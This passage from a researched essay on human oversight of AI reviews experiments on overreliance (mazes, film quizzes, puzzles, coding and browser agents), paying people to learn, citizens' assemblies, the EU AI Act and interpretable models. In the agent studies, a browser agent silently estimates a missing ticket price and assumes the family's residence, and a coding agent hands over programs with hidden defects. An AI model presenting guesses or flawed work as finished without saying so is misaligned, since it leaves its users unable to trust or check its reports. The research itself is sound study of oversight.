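| Right where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus backfired because participants realised they could choose to work alone, enter the AI's answer anyway and collect the extra 3 pence. The rate of such matching answers was 45 percent with the flat bonus and 17 percent with ordinary pay. Some of the matches must have been honest, because a person who works out a photograph alone will often agree with the AI. But several participants said they had copied the AI's answers for the bonus.

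Both bonuses had a large effect on whether people tried but a very small effect on their accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in overall accuracy were significant, using a test that gives more weight to people who finished more photographs. But each difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to detect with groups of 60. The targeted bonus looks more useful on the photographs where people tend to beat the AI, since accuracy there rose by about 7 points, but it also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages suggests that they got about 15 photographs right in the five minutes, compared with 16 for people on ordinary pay.

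Much of the acceptance of the AI's advice was therefore a choice that a few pence could change. But most of the extra attempts did not produce better answers, probably because many of the photographs were hard to make out in the few seconds available.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

The idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit goes back to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). Earlier experimenters had found that people accepted an AI's wrong answers just as often when it gave explanations, and some had blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected instead that the explanations had been too much work to check.

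In five studies, 731 people in total had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5 percent of the time, so participants could have caught most of the AI's mistakes. In some versions, the AI also highlighted its route through the maze, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

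The highlighted route did not clearly change overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares wide. This fits the theory, because solving a small maze takes little more effort than following a highlighted line through it. In a large maze, following the line is far easier than solving the maze without it.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the line with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). People accepted more wrong answers than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. The researchers also made the mistake obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it.

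Higher pay also led people to accept fewer wrong answers in a study where 114 people solved large mazes for either 1 cent or 50 cents each. But highlighting the route reduced overreliance more than twice as much as the higher pay did, on the scale the researchers used. In the last study, 76 people valued an explanation more, in money terms, when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

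These results are good evidence that overreliance can be a choice, because the participants could do the task and checked more when checking took less effort or was better rewarded. They needed to know only whether the AI's route crossed a wall, not how the AI had found it. An official looking at a score of 0.8 has no comparable visible error to look for, and may have no easy way to check the score.

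### When the AI is usually wrong

A person who doubts both herself and the AI can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that option in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

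People without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions in the first experiment and 44 percent in the second. People who could ask the AI declined 6 and 3 percent. Study 3 added financial incentives for half of its 843 participants. They gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, and they saw a reminder of these terms with every question.

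| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. People who had access to AI and had money at stake got 16 percent of the questions right and 76 percent wrong, so on average they would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI would have lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

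Misplaced confidence explains that loss better than laziness does, because declining to answer takes less effort than asking an AI. Study 2 asked people how sure they were on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without AI averaged 30 and people with it averaged 76. Someone who had a 76 percent chance of being right would gain about 5 cents by answering. Answering therefore made sense given what people with AI believed, but their belief about the AI was wrong.

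In Study 3, money did lead some people to ask the AI about fewer questions, 4.5 of the six instead of 5.3, and the share they got right rose from 11 to 16 percent. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity", which seems right for some of the answers people lost by using AI. The researchers assigned people at random, so those with AI could presumably have got about 28 percent right without it, and the money recovered about a third of the difference between 11 and 28 percent.

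Participants probably could not have got the other answers right. Without AI, financial incentives barely changed accuracy in Study 3 (27 percent with them, 28 percent without), presumably because trying harder rarely helps people remember details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. In Study 2, accuracy rose from 28 to 33 percent, so effort may help a little.

People were just as reluctant to decline questions when they had not asked for advice. When the AI's answer appeared automatically in Study 4, the share of questions that people declined fell from 35 to 1 percent without money at stake, and from 39 to 7 percent with it. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that would fool this AI, and they did not warn participants that it was unusually likely to be wrong. Stronger models often got all but the hardest question right, so trusting an AI about films may be reasonable in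 ordinary life.

### Adding feedback to the money

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a way to discover that the AI was unreliable. Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71 percent when its answer was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about four times in five.

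In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20 to 42 percent. Accuracy on all the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong rose from 31 to 46 percent.

But with pay and feedback, accuracy also rose without the chatbot, from 42 to 64 percent. Wrong advice from the chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without pay and feedback and 19 points with them. The comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but the incentives clearly did not remove the effect.

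Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their results do not quite establish that people stopped thinking, as the name suggests. Someone who thinks hard about a puzzle and arrives at the tempting but wrong answer will accept the same answer from a chatbot. Even with pay and feedback, people working alone got more than a third of the puzzles wrong, so some who followed the chatbot probably could not see its mistake.

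The experiment also cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Money gives people a reason to check, and feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes. A third group with feedback but no money would have shown whether people had been unwilling to check or too confident to see the need. The feedback also had little time to work, because each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles, and it was wrong on about half of them.

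### Which mistakes people miss in an agent's work

When an AI agent delivers finished work, such as a program or a shopping basket, the person checking it has to work out where a mistake might be. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people do this as each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a defect that an automatic check did not catch. They had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

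One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's program ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. The other 43 got through for different reasons.

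| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Only the six people in the first row clearly made too little effort. In the last three rows, 14 defects survived even though the participant had tested for specific problems, which suggests a lack of skill. The 23 general checks are harder to classify, because a person who asks the agent to "check" its own code may be saving effort or may not know what else to test.

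Skill seemed to matter, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Most participants did not realise they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, they saw how their programs had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Since they improved this much within one session, they had not been at the limit of their ability in the first half, although practice may have helped as much as the feedback.

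*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none worked out the right answer.

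The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. Such an assumption is hard to catch because every later step can be correct. Checkers also have to think of a question that the agent never raised, so a person who misses the assumption may be radically ignorant rather than careless.

### How people decide when to look

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it can each happen without the others. A person may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and find nothing. Most of the experiments they review measured only reliance, so they reveal little about why people relied on the answer or didn't. The studies of agents are small, but they show more of what happens before a person decides whether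 to rely on an answer.

Some people decide in line with the acceptance rule. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when a task was unimportant or they were short of time. A participant in the main experiment reported putting in less effort because the tasks had felt low stakes. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, a participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted it anyway.

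Others, including several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, read the final answer and look further only if it seems unlikely. This saves a lot of time, but they will miss an invented ticket price that sounds plausible. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed and may not have been equally hard.

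An obvious failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the automatic check had failed. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the drop matches what one of the interviewees said, that they stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing a good job.

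Making an AI's work easier to inspect does not always help people judge it. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. People who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds rather than 271. But participants overall were not meaningfully more accurate, making 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the old one. Those who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 rather than 3.6.

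### Choice, inability and misplaced confidence

The mazes are the clearest case of people choosing not to check, since they could solve the mazes and checked more when checking was easier or paid better. The photographs show a weaker form of this choice, where people stopped accepting the AI's answers when offered a few pence but mostly did not become more accurate. The evidence for inability comes mainly from the coding study, where people tested carefully and still missed or misread the defect, and from the film questions that people without AI answered no better when offered money.

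Misplaced confidence explains why people with money at stake kept giving wrong answers when they could have declined for free. It probably also explains why so many programmers confidently handed in faulty work. General warnings may do little about it. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular AI tends to fail has looked more promising.

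The payments were very small. Apart from Shaw and Nave's lottery, the largest payment for a single answer was 50 cents, for a maze, and nobody could gain more than 60 cents from the film questions. The studies of agents did not vary pay. An official who could lose her job over a bad decision might check far more than these participants did, so the experiments probably understate how much of the problem is choice rather than inability. They are weaker evidence on whether more checking would help her, and in Nairobi most students could not solve the harder problems even for a month's income.

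The tasks were also short. People had about ten seconds for each photograph, and the coding tasks took minutes. Over several years, an official might learn which kinds of claim the model gets wrong, or she might see so many good scores that she stops checking. Much would depend on whether she heard about her mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants learned of theirs immediately, but she might not learn of hers until an appeal months later.

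## Paying and equipping people to learn

If the resident is ignorant by choice, the city can try to make learning worth her while. Subsidized attention means paying, training or freeing people so that they have good reason to learn about a public matter. Under the learning rule, study is worthwhile if p × B × g is greater than c. The city can lower the net cost c by paying her, raise p by giving her more say in the decision, or raise g by training her so that each hour of study improves her accuracy more.

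Training alone does very little for a voter. Her twenty hours with the guide cost her $400 of her time and are worth 80 cents, and even a perfect course that raised her accuracy from 60 to 100 percent would be worth only $1.60. Training matters more to people whose own money depends on the answer. Her neighbour did not study for his appeal because twenty hours would have gained him only $200. If a course taught him as much in eight hours, he should take it, because it would cost him only $160 of his time.

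### Paying people to pass a test

Gibbons discusses paying people who score highly on a basic civics exam, a proposal that the political scientist Arthur Lupia and Ilya Somin have both considered. An advantage of paying for results rather than time is that nobody can earn the money just by sitting in front of the guide.

However, paying everyone would be expensive. Giving each of a million adults $400 for twenty hours of study would cost the city $400 million. In the earlier example, the right decision about the scoring model was worth $5,000 to each of 50,000 claimants, or $250 million in total. The payments would cost more than the decision was worth to claimants, even if they guaranteed the right result. A test on facts that take an hour to learn, such as what the score is for and which politicians are responsible for it, would cost only about $20 million.

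Gibbons mentions the worry that political bias could distort the exam, since somebody has to decide which facts to include. If the benefits office wrote the test, it might ask how many false claims the model had caught but not how many honest claimants the model had flagged. A resident could then pass after learning only one side of the argument.

The payments might also benefit some groups unfairly. An engineer might pass after an hour's reading and keep nearly all of the $400. A resident who reads English poorly might need sixty hours of study, and if that time is worth $1,200 to her, she would lose by studying. The city could instead pay for improvement between two tests, but then people would have a reason to do badly on the first. Somin discussed some of these problems and concluded that the idea at least deserves more sustained analysis. There is little evidence on how people would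 respond to large payments, since the survey experiment that Gibbons cites offered only a dollar per answer.

### Paying and briefing a small group

A citizens' assembly is a much cheaper way to pay people to learn. Organisers choose a small group at random to resemble the wider population, brief its members and ask them for recommendations. If the city paid 101 residents $400 each, it would spend about $40,000, roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of paying everyone.

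Each member also has more influence than an ordinary voter. If the other 100 members vote as if by coin toss, they split evenly about 8 percent of the time. Learning is then worth 0.08 × $5,000 × 0.2, or $80, a hundred times what it was worth to the resident as a voter. But $80 is only a fifth of what her time costs, so the city has to pay her.

The coin-toss assumption overstates the value of learning here too. If each of the others has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right side, they split evenly only about 1 percent of the time, and learning is worth about $10. If they have all studied and reached 80 percent, they will almost never split evenly, and her studying is worth practically nothing. She could reasonably leave the work to them, just as Downs's voters leave it to other voters. Her influence is also smaller if the assembly only gives advice. If the government followed one recommendation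 in ten, the original $80 would fall to $8.

Assemblies partly avoid this problem by teaching people at the meeting. A member who has given up her weekend spends the same hours there whether or not she listens, so learning takes only the added effort of listening. A benefit of $10 might be enough to justify that effort. She also has to discuss the question with other members, which Friedman thought would make people study harder.

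The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland, who met over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL is a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire about AI, of whom 177 were willing to attend all four days. The organisers chose the members from these 177 by a lottery weighted to bring the assembly closer to the region's population in age, sex and education.

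On the first day, a professor explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation. After more expert talks on the second day, the participants narrowed eight groups of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI users, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

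The lottery corrected some of the differences between volunteers and other people. About 49 percent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44 percent of everyone who answered the questionnaire and 38 percent of the final assembly. But only about 2.5 percent of the people invited had volunteered, and the organisers could not correct for any unusual interest in AI among the volunteers. Many members also voted regularly. Learning about public matters may have seemed less of a burden to them than to most people.

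It is unclear how much the members learned. In a final questionnaire, they rated the process highly and on average reported a more favourable view of AI than before. A persuasive lecture could have the same effect without improving anyone's understanding. The final report gives no results from knowledge tests before and after the assembly. The members also discussed AI policy in general, which is easier than explaining how a particular AI-driven system makes its decisions.

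There is also no evidence yet of an effect on policy. The organisers published the proposals in February 2026 as a basis for academic and political discussion, and no public authority had promised to adopt them.

A permanent assembly might have more influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report urging the British government to set up a standing assembly on AI and society, with proper resources and a continuing role in decisions. Members could also use what they learned more than once. If twenty hours of study helped the resident with ten decisions like the one about the scoring model, instead of just one, its value would rise from $80 to $800, twice what it costs her.

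### Training officials and staff

An employer can use paid hours to train the officials who work with the score, and the European Union has made this a legal duty. Article 4 of its AI Act covers organisations that provide AI systems or use them in their work. The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

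An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The EU kept the duty but weakened it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The stated reasons are that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and created extra work, particularly for smaller companies. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

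In its guidance *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says that organisations do not need a standard course, a certificate or a special AI officer. It recommends that they keep training records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. That risk gives employers some reason to care whether the training works, though perhaps only after something has gone wrong.

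A benefits office could therefore meet the new duty by running a suitable course, even if its officials still could not recognise a bad score. The old duty was more ambitious but would have been hard to enforce without an agreed meaning of "sufficient". Downs doubted for a similar reason that governments could compel voters to be well informed. Neither version of the duty requires the office to train claimants, although it has to consider them when deciding what its staff should learn.

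Training also does little for officials who already know enough but have no reason to use their knowledge. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) distinguishes people who lack the competence to oversee AI from people with the wrong incentives. He counts boredom and lack of time among the incentive problems.

Laux also distinguishes people who take part in a decision from those who review it later, because the two groups face different pressures. An auditor, for example, may judge a company leniently if she hopes it will hire her again.

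Laux reports that some researchers doubt whether training can make people competent overseers. Organisations usually introduce AI for tasks at which it already outperforms people, so overseers have to correct a system that on average performs better than they do. Laux proposes six measures that assume overseers will sometimes fail, and predicts how each would affect the two problems.

| Measure | Competence | Incentives |
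|---|---|---|
| Justify the oversight with evidence that it works | Better | Better |
| Rotate auditors | Possibly worse | Better |
| Decide in groups | Possibly better | Better |
| Limit the power of each reviewing body | Possibly better | Better |
| Allow appeals and legal claims | Better | Better |
| Publish how the oversight works | Better | Better |

These are predictions, and Laux is more confident about incentives than about competence. Rotation makes it harder for an auditor to get too close to a company, but each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. The prediction that appeals will improve competence seems optimistic. The threat of an appeal gives an official a reason to look harder, but she will get better at spotting mistakes only if she hears what she got wrong.

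Groups sometimes do better than any of their members. If three officials judge a claim independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If each is right only 61 percent of the time, the majority is still right about 66 percent of the time. But they gain nothing if all three trust the same misleading score. The draft AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, and Laux points out that two is almost always too few to improve accuracy in this way.

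For the first measure, Laux draws on Ben Green's proposal that governments run experiments on how well people and an algorithm work together before relying on human oversight. If the benefits office also varied the reward for catching a bad score, the experiment would double as a stakes test of its officials.

The draft Act also had stricter rules for high-risk systems, whose overseers would need competence, training and authority. The deadlines for these systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

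### Paying for effort without getting accuracy

An assembly cannot overcome a low limit on how well people can understand a system. If the 101 members had to judge the complex scoring model, the city would still spend about $40,000, but twenty hours of study would raise their accuracy by only one percentage point.

The city might do better to ask the assembly instead how many honest claimants the office may investigate for each fraud it finds. Members could decide that if they had reliable figures, though they may not be able to tell whether the model combines hundreds of facts correctly. An independent audit body like the one the Swiss assembly asked for could supply the figures, but its auditors would need access to the data and the skill to analyse it.

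### When education leads sellers to add confusion

Teaching people about a product can also give its seller a reason to change it. Carlin and Manso (2010), in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, model a company that sells several mutual funds. One is clearly best, perhaps because it has the lowest fees. Experts always choose it, while other investors choose at random until they learn which is best, for example by reading a magazine.

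The company earns more from investors who don't know which fund is best, so its profits fall as they learn. It can stop this by paying to change its funds. For instance, it might introduce a new cheap fund and gradually raise the fees on the old one. Experts notice immediately, but everyone else has to start learning again. The company therefore has to decide how long to wait between changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 1,000 investors, half of them experts. It earns $100 a year from each investor who knows the best fund and $150 from each who doesn't. Just after a change, the 500 non-experts bring in an extra $25,000 a year, but this amount shrinks as they learn. Each change costs $10,000. If the company waits t years between changes, its average yearly gain from confusion, ignoring interest, is

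[25,000 × (1 − e^(−λt))/λ − 10,000] / t

Here λ is the speed of learning, and e is about 2.718. If the funds stay the same, a share 1 − e^(−λ) of the non-experts learn within a year which fund is best. The table shows what happens when the company chooses the most profitable t.

| Non-experts who would learn within a year | Time between changes | Yearly cost of changes | Non-experts who don't know the best fund, on average |
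|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2.1 years | $4,700 | 78% |
| 39% | 1.6 years | $6,100 | 68% |
| 63% | 1.4 years | $7,300 | 54% |
| 86% | 1.5 years | $6,700 | 32% |
| 95% | No changes | $0 | Falls towards 0% |

When people learn slowly, the company can wait to change its funds, because most people are still confused a year later. When they learn faster, it has a reason to change the funds more often. But when they learn very fast, the confusion ends too soon to make a change worthwhile. In the last row, a change would bring in at most about $8,300, less than it costs.

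Suppose an education campaign raises the share of non-experts who learn within a year from 22 to 39 percent. If the company kept to its old schedule, the average share of non-experts who don't know the best fund would fall from 78 to 62 percent. But the company responds by changing its funds more often, so the share falls only to 68 percent, which cancels about two-fifths of the benefit.

Investors in this example still end up better informed. Carlin and Manso warn that a small campaign can make society worse off because, in their basic model, the company wastes money on changes. They do not count the higher fees as a loss to society, because the company gains what investors lose. They also point out that real investors face other burdens, such as having to learn again after every change, and that some may give up on the market.

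The effect of training more experts depends on how other people learn. If investors learn on their own, the company always makes fewer changes when there are more experts, because it has fewer people to confuse. If investors learn from each other, a few experts can lead the company to make more changes. With no experts, nobody can spread the knowledge, so the company has no reason to change anything. A few experts start spreading it, which gives the company a reason to make changes, but when there are many experts, the company has too little to gain from doing so. Competition also discourages companies from confusing customers, because each company has fewer customers to profit from.

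Carlin and Manso cite earlier research showing that money funds profit from charging less sophisticated investors more. But their model is theoretical. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no test of their prediction that companies change their products more often where prices vary more.

The model applies less directly to a benefits office, which does not sell anything. Still, if claimants who understand the score win more appeals, the office may save money by keeping them confused. Even without that motive, retraining the scoring system makes the old guide out of date, so a city that pays people to study the guide would get more for its money if the system seldom changed.

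## Requiring systems that are simpler, slower or easier to check

If the resident's understanding ceiling is low, paying her to study will not help much. The city then has to change the system or what she needs to know about it. One way is mandated simplification, a legal requirement that a system, or the explanation of it, be simple enough for its audience to follow. Lawmakers can also require a system to act more slowly, or to produce answers that people can check without knowing how it found them.

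| Requirement | Obstacle it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler system | Too many parts to follow | A scoring model with 15 inputs instead of 315 |
| Simpler account of a complex system | No reasons that a person can use | A letter giving the main reasons for a refusal |
| Slower system | Too little time to react | A five-minute pause in trading |
| Checkable output | Having to follow how the system got its answer | A proof that a computer can check |

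Requiring a system to be simpler or slower does little if its complexity or speed is not the problem. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees would be just as hard to follow if they ran at a tenth of the speed. The selling program behind the 2010 crash already followed a one-line rule, so requiring a simpler program would not have prevented the crash.

### Simpler models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that decisions about matters such as parole and medical treatment should rely on interpretable models. Designers restrict the form of these models so that people can follow them, for example by allowing only a few inputs. The black box models in the title are ones that are secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

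Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something recognisable, such as age or income. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 facts about a person but predicts new arrests no better than a model with three rules about age and past crimes.

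Longer lists of inputs also make errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with n entries is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 73 percent for 130 entries and 14 percent for 15.

Rudin also thinks that researchers compare models in the wrong way, by running them all on one fixed dataset. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On the same data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by examining its models to find and correct errors in the data, and its most accurate models were simple.

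Other researchers treat the loss of accuracy as real but measurable. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) describes a model as the result of a series of easy steps, such as adding one input at a time, and uses this to calculate how much accuracy a designer loses by keeping the steps simple. A city could use such a figure to decide whether a simpler model is worth the lost accuracy. Suppose 52 percent of the investigations a complex model recommends uncover a real problem, compared with 50 percent for a simple model. In 1,000 investigations, the simple model would send officials to 20 more honest households. But if staff could understand the simple model well enough to find and remove a bad rule that caused 40 needless investigations, it would end up more accurate than the complex one.

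Newer evidence makes Rudin's claim look less general. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, tested a large neural network on structured data, where Rudin expected little difference between simple and complex models. On average, the network beat the best earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows, but an average over many tasks does not show how much accuracy a benefits office would lose by choosing a simple model. The COMPAS result may not carry over to other tasks either, because new arrests may be hard for any model to predict. It makes sense for an office to build a simple model and measure the difference before it buys a complex one. Rudin wrote that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice and finance.

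Companies have little reason to offer the simple version, because they cannot easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone could copy. Rudin saw no solution to this except policy.

Even models that experts call interpretable can be hard to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what various models would predict, and how a prediction would change if one input changed. People made more mistakes as the number of operations rose. A law that required only an "interpretable" model would therefore not ensure that a claimant could follow it.

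### People who saw the formula and missed the mistake

Following a model is also different from noticing when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model had either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its formula and predictions or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models' predictions were nearly always identical, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

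In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the price it predicted was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

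The formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told some participants in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected the model better in the third experiment, where everyone wrote down their own estimates before learning about the model. They could therefore make the correction, but did not notice that one was needed. Participants in the first three experiments earned a flat fee, so the results do not show whether a reward for accuracy would have made them look more carefully.

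A benefits office could copy both remedies by having officials judge a claim before they see its score and by flagging unusual claims. The flags would help only with the kinds of unusual claims that someone had anticipated.

### Laws that require an explanation

A law can also leave the system complex but require a simpler account of it. The EU's AI Act has two such duties for high-risk systems, which include many that public authorities use to decide on benefits. One, in Article 13, requires suppliers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers, to interpret its output. In the benefits office, this would help the official rather than the claimant.

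Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The resident could probably ask for an explanation if the office demanded $5,000 from her because of a score. If the score led only to a home visit, the office might argue that the effect on her was too small.

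The two duties take effect on different dates. The European Union's 2026 amendment postponed Article 13 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make the systems they already use comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation. The amendment did not change that date, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a claimant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may face a dispute over whether it covers her case yet.

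The delay happened partly because European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that suppliers were meant to follow. They had published one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment provided more time but changed little of substance.

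Article 86 also gives way to other EU law. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that it matters only when a person has no right to an explanation under the EU's data protection rules. How useful the explanation will be depends on what counts as a "main element". The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people should learn which specific data went into a decision and how the system used them. With that much detail, the resident would see that the office still listed her brother as living at her address. A letter saying that "household circumstances" had raised her score might satisfy a looser reading of "main element", but would not help her find the error.

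American lenders have had a similar duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons if the applicant asks. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders are not excused from this duty because their algorithms are too complex to explain. The circular only interpreted the law, so the duty would survive its withdrawal. Under that interpretation, a lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone must change the model or stop using it. This puts the burden of an incomprehensible model on the lender rather than the applicant.

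### Explanations that people ignore, and explanations that are wrong

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and people have to read them, understand them and use them in a decision. A failure at any step makes the disclosure useless. Plainer wording does not solve the problem, because the subject itself is often complicated, and a notice short enough for people to read leaves out things that matter.

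Reading one notice also leaves less time for the others. Reading ten a day for five minutes each would take about 300 hours a year, so skipping them is rational even if each is short and clear. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

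This argument is much stronger against notices that go to everyone than against explanations that people request. Article 86 applies only when somebody asks. A software buyer has little to gain from reading a licence, but a claimant who has to repay $5,000 has a great deal to gain from reading a page about her own case, provided the page is accurate and she can understand it.

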